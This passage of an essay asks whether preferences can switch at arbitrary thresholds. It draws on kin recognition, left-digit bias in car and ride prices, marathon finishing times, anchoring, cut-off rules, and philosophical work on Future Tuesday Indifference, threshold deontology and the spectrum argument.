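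The results pointed to two cues. One is having seen one's own mother care for the sibling as a newborn, a cue that usually only older siblings have. The other is how many years the two children lived in the same home, which matters most for people who lack the first cue. Someone can therefore come to feel like a brother to an unrelated child. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a paper on households that combine children from different relationships, likewise reports that living together has more influence than genetic relatedness.

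The index generally rises with time spent together, so this account doesn't require a sudden change. The evidence about time together is also mixed. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, the number of years with a same-sex sibling affected disgust, other negative emotions and moral judgements about incest, but the number of years with an opposite-sex sibling didn't show the same pattern. The study had too little data to explain the difference.

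*Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* proposes something closer to a threshold, with stronger aversion between brothers and sisters born less than three years apart, because both are likely to seek care from the same parents and play together at an early age. This is difficult to test because a child with a younger sibling has usually also seen their mother caring for the baby, which is the stronger cue of kinship.

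A gradual index can still produce sharp changes in behaviour. Suppose a man helps his stepsister whenever the index, multiplied by her benefit, exceeds his cost. To use made-up numbers, suppose the index rises by 0.03 for each year they shared a home. If helping her would cost him $200 and benefit her by $1,000, he agrees if they lived together for seven years but refuses if they did for six. If the cost is $400 instead, he agrees only if they lived together for at least fourteen years. His threshold depends on the cost, like the second donor's stopping point, so it isn't a switch in what he values.

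### Thresholds with a known cause

A biologist who knows how long mouse pregnancy lasts can predict roughly where the male's switch will be, so stating it adds few bits to her description of the mouse. The threshold isn't arbitrary by the definition used so far, because the mouse's biology explains its location. A biologist who knew nothing about mouse pregnancy might still think the male's count was arbitrary.

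If a donor cares only about her neighbours, her threshold rises as soon as people move into her town. A male mouse's count doesn't adjust so quickly. If pregnancies suddenly lasted five days longer, he would still stop killing pups on the old schedule, and selection might take many generations to change it. The length of pregnancy explains why his threshold evolved where it did, but the threshold doesn't change with it during his lifetime.

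This makes inherited switches hard to extrapolate. A male under artificial lighting could stop at the right count but on the wrong day. A woman who grew up apart from her full brother may feel little concern for him, even though the mechanism behind her concern evolved to pick out relatives. An observer could describe her as caring about people she grew up with, or as caring about relatives but identifying them unreliably. Both descriptions pick out the same people in most families, but not in hers. Evolutionary history supports the second as an account of the mechanism's function, but she may value the people she grew up with and not care what benefits her genes.

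Knowing what caused a preference also does not show that it is reasonable. If a gene made someone indifferent to any pain that would fall on a future Tuesday, the gene would explain the choice of day, but it would not give anyone a reason to prefer agony on Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. The mouse's count has a benefit that explains why the switch comes when it does, but the threshold at 7,413 has no known benefit of this kind. An observer who suspects that evolution produced that threshold would need to find both a benefit and an inherited signal that could keep the count.

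## Thresholds found in people's choices

If many people's preferences switched at the same point, a large enough record of their choices would show a sudden change there. Economists have found such changes in used-car prices, demand for rides and marathon finishing times, all at round numbers. It is less clear whether these changes come from what people value. A switch in only one person's preferences could also go unnoticed in a record that combines millions of people.

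### Used cars

Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Heuristic Thinking and Limited Attention in the Car Market*, studied more than 22 million used cars sold at US wholesale auctions between 2002 and 2008. Cars with 79,900 to 79,999 miles sold for about $210 more on average than cars with 80,000 to 80,100 miles, but for only about $10 less than cars with 79,800 to 79,899. Among cars of the same make, model, body style and age, prices still typically fell by $150 to $200 at the 10,000-mile marks up to 100,000, and by about $20 at the 1,000-mile marks.

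Lacetera and colleagues explain the drops with a model in which a buyer fully takes in the first digit of the mileage but ignores a fraction θ of the rest:

perceived mileage = part given by the first digit + (1 − θ) × remainder

At the estimated θ of 0.31, buyers ignore 31% of the miles past the last 10,000-mile mark. They perceive 79,999 miles as 70,000 + 0.69 × 9,999, or about 76,900, but perceive 80,000 correctly, so the last mile feels like about 3,100 miles. About 30% of a car's depreciation from mileage happens at the 10,000-mile marks.

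In this model, the buyer's preference function has no switch. She wants low mileage, and the price jumps only because of how she reads the number. Several other findings support this. In Canada, where odometers show kilometres, prices fell at the 10,000-kilometre marks but not at the 10,000-mile marks. The drops were larger for cars that lose value quickly, which fits the model because 3,100 imaginary miles would take more off the price of those cars. In a survey, students who tried to recall the mileages of two cars they had looked at got the first digit right more than 90% of the time, the second just over half the time, and each later digit less than 15% of the time.

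The model also predicts that prices barely change at 110,000 miles, because the first digit stays the same. The drop there was only $3 for cars from rental and leasing companies and $37 for cars from dealers. But at 120,000 miles the drops were $130 and $81, so buyers must give some special attention to the second digit of a six-digit number.

Expiring warranties would be a good reason for cars to lose value at a threshold, but they don't explain all the price drops. The large makers' warranties ended at 36,000, 50,000, 60,000 or 100,000 miles, while prices also fell at 20,000, 40,000, 70,000 and 80,000 miles and didn't fall significantly at 36,000.

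All the buyers at these auctions were professional dealers. Even if they had no threshold in how they valued mileage themselves, they might have paid extra for a car just below a mark because they expected their customers to misread the odometer. Lacetera and colleagues found signs of this: dealers who bought many cars took a larger share of those just below a mark. Prices also fell by about $60 for cars within 50 miles of the next mark, where a few test drives could push them past it. *Estimating the Effect of Salience in Wholesale and Retail Car Markets* found similar drops in the prices that ordinary customers paid, and concluded that customers' limited attention causes the drops at auction. On this account, the dealers were responding to a threshold in retail prices that their customers' mistakes had created.

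### Ride prices

In *Left-Digit Bias at Lyft* (2023), List, Muir and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller purchases. They analysed about 612 million price requests made to the ride company Lyft in 2019. Between 50.1% and 50.4% of people took a ride at prices from $10.96 to $10.99, compared with between 48.6% and 48.8% at prices from $11.00 to $11.03. Nearly all of the fall came between $10.99 and $11.00.

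For these riders, θ is about 0.5, so they perceive $18.42 as $18.21. Cutting a price from $14.00 to $13.99 has about the same effect as a 50-cent cut would have if riders read prices accurately. List and colleagues then ran an experiment with 21 million riders, in which Lyft randomly gave some of them prices just below a whole dollar instead of just above it. They again estimated θ at about 0.5.

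Many Lyft customers could choose between a standard ride and a cheaper one shared with strangers. When the standard price crossed a whole dollar, some switched to the shared ride. If riders are misreading the price, an estimate of θ based on the standard rides Lyft lost should match one based on the shared rides it gained. List and colleagues' estimates all fell between 0.43 and 0.51. Estimates for different groups of riders were also close to 0.5, although some groups were much more sensitive to price. This similarity would be surprising if each group had its own dislike of whole-dollar prices.

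The effect also appears in retail sales. In *More than a Penny's Worth*, Strulov-Shlain studied sales of 3,500 products at 25 American retail chains. Customers responded to a one-cent increase from a price ending in 99 as if it were more than 20 cents.

Hourly wages bunch at round numbers, and Dube, Manning and Naidu (2020) attribute this to employers rather than workers in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*. To test whether workers misread a wage of $9.99 as much lower than $10, they offered people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, randomly chosen wages for the same task. They found no jump in people's willingness to work at round wages. They argue that employers have enough power over wages that setting them imprecisely reduces profits only slightly.

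### What combined records hide

List and colleagues assume that each rider has a maximum value for a ride and accepts if the perceived price is below it. Each rider's demand therefore stops abruptly at that value, even though total demand mostly falls gradually as the price rises.

If θ is 0.5, a rider who values a trip at $14.20 stops accepting at $14.40, because he perceives that price as $14.20. A rider who values it at $14.40 stops at $14.80. But a rider who values it at $14.60 still accepts at $14.99, which he perceives as about $14.50, and refuses at $15.00, as does everyone else whose value is between $14.50 and $15. If riders' values are spread evenly between $14 and $15, half of them stop at exactly $15.00, and the others stop at various prices between $14 and $15. A graph of their combined demand shows one jump, at $15.00, though each rider has a sharp stopping point.

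The same averaging would hide arbitrary thresholds. If a million donors each stopped caring at a randomly chosen number up to a million, on average one donor would stop at each number, and their combined giving would fall in an almost perfectly straight line. An economist who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that donors lose interest gradually, when each one stops abruptly.

Studying people individually would avoid this problem, but detecting a small change takes a lot of data. List and colleagues say that no rider made enough choices for them to estimate that rider's θ precisely. By a rough calculation, detecting a drop in acceptance from 50.1% to 48.7% would take about 20,000 offers on each side of the threshold. Lyft made 1.7 million offers between $10.96 and $11.03, but it could never make enough to one rider.

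A donor who nearly always gives to the first 7,413 people and nearly always refuses after that would be far easier to detect. By the earlier calculation, about a dozen offers would be enough if some were beyond her threshold.

### Reference points

People often judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, such as what they have now, what they paid or what they were aiming for. In prospect theory, the best-known account of this, an outcome below the reference point counts as a loss, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. This difference is called loss aversion. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give an example, in which x is the gain or loss:

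v(x) = √x for gains, and v(x) = −2√|x| for losses

Gaining $100 is worth 10 to this person and losing $100 is worth −20, so she would turn down an even chance of either.

The rule changes at the person's reference point. If she receives $500 and gets used to having it, the threshold rises by $500. Her preferences do switch at a threshold, but her situation determines where it is. A learner that already keeps track of what she has only needs to add a clause and a factor of 2, because it can locate the switch without an extra number.

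The donor's threshold of 7,413 could also be a reference point. She might have helped 7,413 people last year and want to match that total, which would explain the number just as the population of her home town could.

### Marathon times

Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, looked for goals that act as thresholds in about 9.5 million marathon finishing times. 51.4% more runners finished in the minute before three hours than in the minute after. The difference was 29.6% at 4:00, 21.7% at 3:30, and 8.6% at 3:20. In the four minutes before 4:00, 47,363 more runners finished than expected from a smooth curve.

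A goal could produce such a cluster in several ways. Reaching it could bring a sudden jump in satisfaction, so that a runner on course for 4:01 makes a final effort to get under four hours. Or each minute could matter more to a runner who is behind his goal than to one ahead of it. Suppose saving a minute is worth 2 to him if he is slower than four hours and 1 if he is faster, and each minute saved takes more effort than the last. If saving another minute at four hours takes effort equivalent to 1.5, he will push himself to reach four hours but go no faster. So will every runner for whom that effort is between 1 and 2.

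Satisfaction can also change curvature at the goal without a jump or a sudden change in slope. For example, once a runner has reached his goal, each extra minute gained could be worth less than the one before, which gives him a reason to ease off. Allen and colleagues show that any of these patterns can cause bunching, and report that a separate study found all of them in marathon runners' satisfaction ratings. Finishing times alone can't show which pattern matters most, because runners don't control their times exactly.

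The runners were clearly responding to the clock during the race. Over the last 2.2 kilometres, those on course to finish close to four hours slowed by 6% to 8%, while those on course to finish some minutes earlier or later slowed by 8% to 11%. Runners also seem to have set new goals as they went along. Some were on course at halfway to beat a round-number time by at least 15 minutes but then slowed badly, and their finishing times still bunched just below it.

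Other explanations account for little of the bunching. Most of the runners had no chance of winning prize money. Certain times qualify runners for the Boston Marathon, but three hours hasn't been a qualifying time since 1989. Many large marathons provide pacemakers for round-number finishes, but the bunching also appears in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which are very unlikely to have official pacemakers.

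It is also unlikely that runners were misreading their times the way car buyers misread mileages. If they were, about as many should have bunched at 3:20 as at 3:30, since the tens digit of the minutes changes at both times, but far more bunched at 3:30. Runners even bunched slightly at some quarter-hour marks, where the tens digit doesn't change.

The marathon results are therefore better evidence for a switch in values than the car or ride prices. A runner who finishes in 4:01 knows what time he ran and may be much less pleased than if he had run 3:59. But Allen and colleagues acknowledge that a runner may want to beat four hours because his friends will be more impressed, so part of the effect could come from a switch in his friends' judgement.

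Pope and Simonsohn (2011), in *Round Numbers as Goals*, found similar behaviour outside running. Professional baseball players tried to finish the season with a batting average just above .300 instead of just below it. Students were more likely to retake the SAT, an American college admissions test, if they had just missed a round-number score. But clubs and colleges might reward round numbers, so the pattern is weaker evidence about what the players and students valued for its own sake.

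### Personal goals

Some marathon runners have goals that aren't round numbers. In a survey that Allen and colleagues cite, 86.3% of marathon runners had a goal for their time, and 70.5% of these had chosen a multiple of ten minutes. The rest had other goals, perhaps a friend's time or a pace of exactly eight minutes per mile, which gives a finish of about 3:30.

If these goals affect runners in the same way, many people have thresholds that the combined data can't reveal. Allen and colleagues followed some runners from year to year and found very little bunching at a runner's previous time in the same marathon. They couldn't test for bunching at a friend's time.

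People may also differ in how much a threshold matters to them. *Do males differ from females in the way they set and meet goals?* (Allen and Dechow, 2019) found that male runners care more than female runners about beating a round-number time. A single estimate for all runners would overstate the effect for many women and understate it for many men.

### Why the known thresholds are cheap to describe

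| Where the change occurs | Size of the change | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Used cars at 10,000-mile marks | Price falls by about $150 to $200 | Customers misread mileages |
| Lyft rides at $11.00 | Acceptance falls by about 1.4 percentage points | Riders misread prices |
| Marathon times at three hours | 51.4% more finishers in the minute before than in the minute after | Runners, and perhaps their friends, value reaching a goal |

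A switch at a single round number takes fewer bits to describe than a switch at 7,413. The odometer pattern takes even fewer bits, because one formula produces every drop. The formula needs a clause that separates the first digit from the rest, and a value for θ, which takes about 7 bits if two decimal places are enough. Nine unrelated thresholds between 10,000 and 100,000 would take about 270 bits at the earlier rate of 30 bits each.

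People's minds may favour simple rules, which would explain this pattern, but the way researchers find thresholds could also produce it. In combined records, a threshold shows up only if many people share it, and people are far more likely to share a round number than a non-round one. The data would therefore look much the same if people also had many individual thresholds at non-round numbers.

The marathon data give some evidence against shared thresholds at awkward times. Allen and colleagues tested for a jump at every minute from 2:40 to 7:00, and the largest jumps were at the hours and half-hours. If runners had a common reason to care about 3:47, that reason had no comparable effect.

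### Coherent arbitrariness

An arbitrary number can affect people's valuations even when it isn't a threshold. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments showing that irrelevant numbers, which psychologists call anchors, strongly influence how people first value familiar products and simple experiences. In some experiments, the number came from the participant's social security number.

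Later valuations were consistent with the first. In a made-up example, someone with a low anchor might offer $10 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $15 for a better one, while someone with a high anchor might offer $30 and $45. Both would pay 50% more for the better bottle. An observer who saw only one set of prices would have no reason to suspect that an irrelevant number had determined their level.

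Ariely and colleagues found that the effect didn't fade as people gained experience with a product, and that markets didn't necessarily reduce it. It also occurred when people weren't paying in cash. They conclude that the demand curves economists estimate from market data may not reveal what people truly want. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable until a person makes a first decision, which fixes them.

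These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that learners avoid needless complexity. People picked up the anchor even though it told them nothing about the product, and Ariely and colleagues argue that this behaviour can't be explained as a rational response to information. So people can acquire an arbitrary price from a single irrelevant experience, and an arbitrary price takes about as many bits to write down as an arbitrary threshold of similar size.

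However, someone pricing a wine they have never bought has to get a number from somewhere, and the anchor provides one. A preference function doesn't need a threshold, so the donor doesn't have to find a number at which to stop caring about people. In these experiments, the anchor moved all the valuations up or down together without adding a break.

An arbitrary level of valuation can still produce an arbitrary stopping point. The second donor, whose concern fades gradually, stops at 7,413 when the price is ten dollars per person. If a different anchor had doubled all her valuations, she would have stopped at 14,826, even though her concern fades gradually in both cases.

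### Cut-off rules for products

Shoppers often use cut-offs deliberately. Someone choosing a used car might consider only those with less than 80,000 miles that cost less than $10,000. A rule is called conjunctive if a product must pass every test, and disjunctive if passing any one is enough. Jedidi and Kohli report that both kinds are well documented, from what shoppers say as they choose and from their later accounts. People use them to separate acceptable products from unacceptable ones when there are many options or the decision is complex or unfamiliar.

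The usual alternative is a model that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, so that a strength in one feature can make up for a weakness in another. Under the shopper's cut-off, no discount makes up for a mileage of 81,000. She may value an 81,000-mile car almost as much as a 79,000-mile one, and use the cut-off just to avoid comparing every car on the market.

In 2010, the marketing researcher John Hauser and colleagues used cut-off rules to predict which satellite navigation devices people would consider buying. Their rules could combine several lists of requirements, as in "a long battery life and a bright screen, or a low price". They kept the rules simple because they believed shoppers do too. The researchers tested the rules on choices they had held back, and the rules predicted these better than ten other methods, including ones based on weighted features.

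A limit on complexity is useful because there are so many possible rules. A list can require, forbid or ignore each of 16 yes-or-no features, which gives about 43 million possible lists. Joining two lists with "or" gives nearly a thousand trillion rules. Thirty yes-or-no judgements can form only about a billion patterns, so many of these rules must fit any shopper equally well. Preferring short rules is a reasonable way to choose among them if shoppers have trouble applying long ones.

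The same preference for simplicity causes mistakes when a shopper's real rule has a rare exception. Suppose she also accepts any waterproof device, and only one of the thirty test devices is waterproof. A penalised learner will probably treat her interest in that device as an accident and leave out the exception. It still predicts 29 of her 30 judgements correctly, but it will be wrong about nearly every waterproof device it later judges for her.

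Leaving out a real cut-off can do more damage. Suppose a shopper refuses any phone whose battery lasts less than ten hours, and a model with weighted features estimates that each hour of battery life is worth $40 to her. The model predicts most of her choices well, because phones with poor batteries are rarely much better in other ways. But if a system searches the whole market for the phone with the highest predicted score, it may pick a heavily discounted phone with a nine-hour battery, which she would refuse at any price.

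Product studies usually reveal little about where a numerical cut-off falls, because they test only a few versions of each feature. If a study offers devices at $250, $300, $350 and $400, a shopper with a limit of $317 makes the same choices as one with a limit of $340. A cut-off can fall in only three gaps between those prices, so specifying the gap takes less than two bits. Such a study can show that people use cut-offs, but not whether they put them at arbitrary numbers.

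### Large-scale models of risky choice

Machine learning has allowed researchers to test much more flexible theories of choice. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on choices between gambles, reported in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They expressed each theory as a neural network that could produce only the patterns the theory allowed, then fitted the network to the data.

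The theories differ in how flexible they are. In the simplest, a chance p of winning x dollars is worth p × x. Expected utility theory replaces x with a function u(x), which can have almost any shape. Prospect theory also replaces p with a weight w(p), so it can describe people who treat a 1% chance as if it were larger. In more flexible models, the value of one gamble can depend on what the other gamble offers.

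Peterson and colleagues recovered earlier discoveries about risky choice and found a model more accurate than existing theories. Their model keeps much of the older theories' structure, so the improvement didn't require abandoning simple explanations altogether. But it suggests that the simplest theories miss part of how people choose, and that a large dataset can justify the extra complexity.

An experiment like this could detect a threshold that most people share, such as a change in the slope of u at zero. It is much less suited to detecting one person's threshold at, say, $37, because the researchers fit the same functions to everyone's choices. Even a shared threshold could look gradual, since neural networks are slow to learn sharp edges.

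*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, by Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, extends this approach by combining the two methods in its title. Such a combination can affect which thresholds a learner finds. If a theory provides "is this a loss?" as an input, the learner needs only one test to represent a switch at zero, but that input doesn't help it represent a switch at $37.

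For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90,000 decisions across more than 2,400 games in which the result depends on what another player does. A neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

The data contain about 38 decisions per game. If half of the players choose a move, an estimate from 38 decisions will typically be off by about 8 percentage points. The network can find a common pattern by combining many similar games, but one player with an unusual threshold would have almost no effect on that pattern.

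Overall accuracy is also a poor test for rare thresholds. Suppose one person in 20 has a private threshold that changes her answer to one question in ten. A model that ignores these thresholds gets at most one extra answer in 200 wrong. Researchers comparing two models could easily overlook a difference of half a percentage point, or decide that it didn't justify the extra complexity. To find such people, they would have to ask each person many questions on both sides of a possible threshold and check whether the model's mistakes about that person all fell on one side.

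## Thresholds in moral judgement

Records of people's choices can show that a preference switches at some point, but not whether the switch is a mistake. Philosophers have studied that question by imagining people whose preferences switch for no good reason. They have also found that thresholds are hard to avoid in ordinary moral beliefs, such as the belief that killing one person is wrong unless it saves enough others.

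### Parfit's invented people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. He cares about his own pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than a sore throat next Wednesday. He knows the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and he has no theory about what makes Tuesdays special. Another of Parfit's characters cares about anyone suffering within a mile of him, but hardly at all about people just beyond that.

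Parfit was arguing against a view, going back to David Hume, that a desire can rest on a false belief but can't be irrational in itself. The two men in his examples have their facts right and can rank their options consistently, so if their preferences are irrational, the fault must lie in the preferences themselves. According to Parfit, the fault is that each man draws a line where nothing relevant changes. The donor who stops at the 7,413th person does the same.

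Sharon Street replied in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" that the man is less obviously irrational when imagined in detail. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways she fills in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so he schedules the agony on Monday and tries to cancel it on Tuesday, almost as if someone else took over his body once a week. In the other, the man, whom Street calls Indy, stays indifferent on Tuesday. She supposes that an odd evolutionary history has left him detached from pain on Tuesdays, like a monk who stays calm on hot coals. Since the pain doesn't make Indy suffer, his lack of concern about it seems sensible.

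Chappell objects that Indy's preferences aren't really about Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. Chappell prefers a purer case, a man whose mind works the same way every day and whose preference refers to Tuesday as such. Suppose both men must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, inflicted by a machine that also makes them believe it is Wednesday. The truly indifferent man picks Tuesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

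Chappell seems right that Street's story changes the example. The story gives the switch a cause in Indy's biology, so his threshold is no longer arbitrary in the sense used so far. But Chappell's verdict on the case without such a cause rests on intuition, and a follower of Hume could still find the man in that case strange without calling him irrational.

### Irrational preferences that people have

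Even if Parfit's man is irrational, it doesn't follow that nobody could be like him. Almost everyone has a preference that some philosophers criticise on similar grounds. In another of Parfit's cases, you wake up in hospital with amnesia. A nurse tells you that you either had a painful four-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people hope they have already had the longer one, which means their concern about pain switches at the present moment.

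Dougherty (2015, *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*) argues that future bias is irrational because it leads people to make bad trades. He imagines Victoria, who minds five hours of past pain only as much as one hour of future pain. On Saturday she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. By the end of her shift on Sunday, those five hours count as only one, so by her own standard she has four more to do. If she kept reasoning like this, she would work 25 hours before going home.

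Dougherty also discusses David Brink's criticisms of the bias, which looks arbitrary because people have it about pain but not about disgrace, and about their own pain but not the pain of people far away. Dougherty accepts that his conclusion is deeply counterintuitive. If he is right, though, the bias is nearly universal despite being irrational.

A simplicity penalty doesn't explain why people have this bias and not Future Tuesday Indifference. A switch at the present moment has a short description because anyone who makes plans already keeps track of the present. But a switch on Tuesdays has a short description too, since picking out one day of the week takes less than three bits. Adding the earlier figure of 10 bits for the clause and the new rule, the odds against it are only about 8,000 to 1. Someone who thinks in miles can specify the altruist's threshold in one word, while someone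 who thinks in metres has to specify 1,609.

A better explanation is that Tuesday comes every week, so anyone who began to ignore future Tuesdays would have about fifty chances a year to discover that pain on a Tuesday still hurts. The donor's threshold is never tested this way if nobody ever offers her the 7,414th person. The absence of people who ignore future Tuesdays is therefore poor evidence about whether preferences switch in situations that people have never faced.

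### Killing one person to save many

Many people believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better result. Philosophers call such views deontological. A strict version forbids torturing an innocent person even if a hidden nuclear device will otherwise kill a million others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* also describes threshold deontology, which keeps the prohibition only until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. Torturing one person might be wrong if it saves two people, but permissible if it saves a thousand.

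Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, argues that nobody can give a satisfactory account of where the threshold falls. Suppose terrorists will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Murdering one person to save one hostage is wrong, and a threshold deontologist would agree that murdering one to save 400 is not. This view seems to involve four claims that can't all be true:

1. At some number of hostages, the murder stops being wrong.
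2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

A defender might choose ten as the threshold because ten deaths are far worse than two. Ellis agrees that they are, but replies that this doesn't single out ten. Leaving the decision to a wise person's judgement doesn't help either, unless there is some consideration for that person to judge. Another defence is that the right number exists but nobody knows it. Ellis compares this to the belief that a foetus becomes a person at some unknown moment, which he considers false but not absurd, because there might be more to learn about what a person is. But it is hard to imagine learning anything about saving 27 people that would explain why the threshold falls there.

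All this rests on Ellis's view that the two sides have no common measure. The wrongness of murder doesn't depend on its results, while the value of saving the hostages does. He contrasts this with a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. Speed limits exist to prevent death and injury, so the reasons for and against breaking one here are of the same kind.

Larry Alexander, another critic, worries mainly that thresholds are an ad hoc addition that deontologists adopt to escape counterexamples, according to Hurd's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018). Alexander also points out a strange consequence. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger. Killing an innocent person to save them is forbidden. But if somebody drags one more person into danger, the killing becomes permissible, and all 1,000 survive.

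### Vague thresholds and weighed reasons

According to Ellis, the most popular reply is to deny that there is an exact number. No single grain of sand turns a collection of grains into a heap, yet some collections are clearly heaps and others clearly aren't. Likewise, it could be clearly wrong to murder one person to save another and clearly permissible to murder one to save 400, without there being an exact number at which it becomes permissible.

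Some deontologists propose a range instead of a single threshold. Killing might be forbidden if it saves fewer than 50 people, optional if it saves 50 to 100, and required if it saves more. This fits many people's uncertainty about the middle cases, but a critic's question about the single threshold applies to both ends of the range. The range also takes two numbers to specify rather than one.

A different reply is that the reasons on each side have weights, and the verdict changes when one side becomes heavier. Suppose the reason against killing one person weighs as much as the reason for saving 50. The balance is then n − 50, where n is the number of people saved. It rises by one with each additional person, from −49 when n is 1 to 350 when n is 400, with no jump at 50. The verdict switches there only because an act is either permissible or not, just as the donor whose concern fades stops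 giving when helping one more person is no longer worth ten dollars to her.

Weighing also avoids Alexander's problem if people evaluate whole plans. If a killing weighs as much as 999.5 deaths, it is permissible to kill someone to save 1,000 people but not 999. Someone could drag one more person into danger to bring the number from 999 to 1,000, and then kill to save them. But the whole plan prevents only 999 deaths, because the extra person was safe to begin with, so it is still wrong.

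Something still has to set the weight, but anyone who cares about two things needs some exchange rate between them. A donor, for example, has to decide how much money a life is worth to her. Ellis would reply that murder and saving lives have no exchange rate. Yet people confidently reject murdering one person to save one, and many accept murdering one to save a million, which suggests that they do weigh the two, however roughly.

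This reply may concede too much for deontologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed threshold, which is the same for every kind of wrong, from a sliding scale, which sets higher thresholds for worse wrongs. A fixed threshold is simpler but implausible, because if stepping on a snail and stepping on a baby are both wrong, the same number of lives would have to be at stake to justify either. The sliding scale avoids this, but it may give exactly the same verdicts as a theory that judges acts by their results and gives extra weight to what the agent does. Little about the verdicts would then be distinctively deontological, but people could hold these moral views without any arbitrary switch in what they value.

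### The spectrum argument

A threshold can also follow from beliefs that don't mention one. Philosophers including Larry Temkin, Alastair Norcross and Stuart Rachels developed arguments of this kind in the 1990s. Consider a series of harms that runs from death to a mild headache, with each harm only slightly less severe than the one before. Many people find all three of these claims plausible:

1. One death is worse than any number of mild headaches.
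2. For any number of cases of one harm in the series, some larger number of cases of the next harm is worse.
3. If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

Suppose the series has twelve steps, and that at each step ten times as many cases outweigh the lower severity. Ten cases of total paralysis are then worse than one death. A hundred cases of the next harm are worse than the ten cases of paralysis, and by claim 3 they are also worse than the death. After twelve steps, a trillion headaches are worse than one death, which contradicts claim 1.

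With different multipliers, the figure of a trillion would change, but the claims would still contradict each other. Anyone who keeps claims 1 and 3 has to reject claim 2 for at least one step. At that step, some number of cases of a harm is worse than any number of cases of a slightly milder one.

### Value superiority

*Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) studies the same structure for goods. For most goods, enough of one can make up for the loss of another. You might prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but enough extra days in Copenhagen would probably change your mind. Parfit gives an apparent exception. He would rather have a hundred years of ecstasy than an endless life that is barely worth living and whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes.

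A good is strongly superior to another if one unit of it is better than any amount of the other, and weakly superior if some number of units is. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first item in a finite series is weakly superior to the last, at least one item is weakly superior to its immediate successor. The proof assumes that the ranking is transitive and covers every pair of options. Their results apply to any ranking with the same structure, including a ranking of harms with "worse" in place of "better".

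The proof is short. Suppose that m deaths are worse than any number of headaches, and consider paralysis, the next harm after death.

- If m deaths are also worse than any number of cases of paralysis, the break comes between death and paralysis.
- Otherwise, some number k of cases of paralysis is at least as bad as m deaths. Those k cases are then worse than any number of headaches.

In the latter case, one can repeat the argument with paralysis in place of death. The series is finite, so continuing in this way must eventually reach a break.

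A break can be small. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods, which works equally well for harms. Suppose single cases of three harms have a badness of 5, 3 and 2, and each further case of a harm adds half as much as the one before. The total for the mildest harm always stays below 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, so one case of the worst harm is worse than any number of cases of the mildest. But three cases of the middle harm total 5.25, so they are worse than one case of the worst. Strong superiority therefore holds between the worst and mildest harms, but not between neighbours in the series.

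Weak superiority holds at both steps in this example, since the totals for the three harms approach 10, 6 and 4. Two cases of the worst harm total 7.5, more than any number of cases of the middle harm. The same is true in a finer series, where six cases of a harm with a badness of 5 outweigh any number of cases of a harm with a badness of 4.9. The theorem guarantees at least one break, but one short rule can produce a break at every step. A person can therefore believe, without an arbitrary threshold anywhere along the series, that no number of headaches outweighs a death.

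The drawback of such a rule is that each person's suffering counts for less as more people suffer. Halving is far too fast, so suppose instead that each further headache adds 99.9999% as much as the one before. The total then never exceeds a million times the badness of one headache, and a death worse than that outweighs any number of headaches. But the millionth person's headache counts only 37% as much as the first person's, even though it hurts just as much.

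A ceiling on the total matters here, not how sharply concern falls. The donor who stops at 7,413 has such a ceiling, so anything worth 8,000 to her would outweigh saving any number of people. The donor whose concern fades as 74,130/n has no ceiling, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, though very slowly.

If harms count equally however many there are, the break has to be much sharper. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz express this idea as an independence condition, which says that one object is at least as good as another if and only if replacing the other with it never makes a larger whole worse. Under this condition, weak superiority always amounts to strong superiority. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that a weaker condition is enough. For harms, this means that somewhere in the series a single case of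 one harm would be worse than any number of cases of a slightly milder one.

### Ways out of the spectrum argument

| Response | What it requires people to accept | What has to go into the description |
|---|---|---|
| Count every harm in full | Enough headaches are worse than a death | A weight for each harm |
| Let further cases count less | The millionth headache matters less than the first | The weights and a rate of decline |
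| Accept one sharp step | No number of slightly milder harms can outweigh a certain harm | The weights, a clause and the location of the step |
| Treat comparisons as vague or harms as incomparable | Some comparisons have no definite answer | The weights and the extent of the unclear region |
| Give up transitivity | "Worse than" can go round in a circle | A rule for comparing pairs, since no single set of scores will do |

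Counting every harm in full means rejecting claim 1. On the figures above, it takes a trillion headaches to outweigh one death, which is more than a hundred times the number of people alive. The case could never arise if each person had only one headache, but that won't reassure someone who finds it absurd that any number of headaches could outweigh a death.

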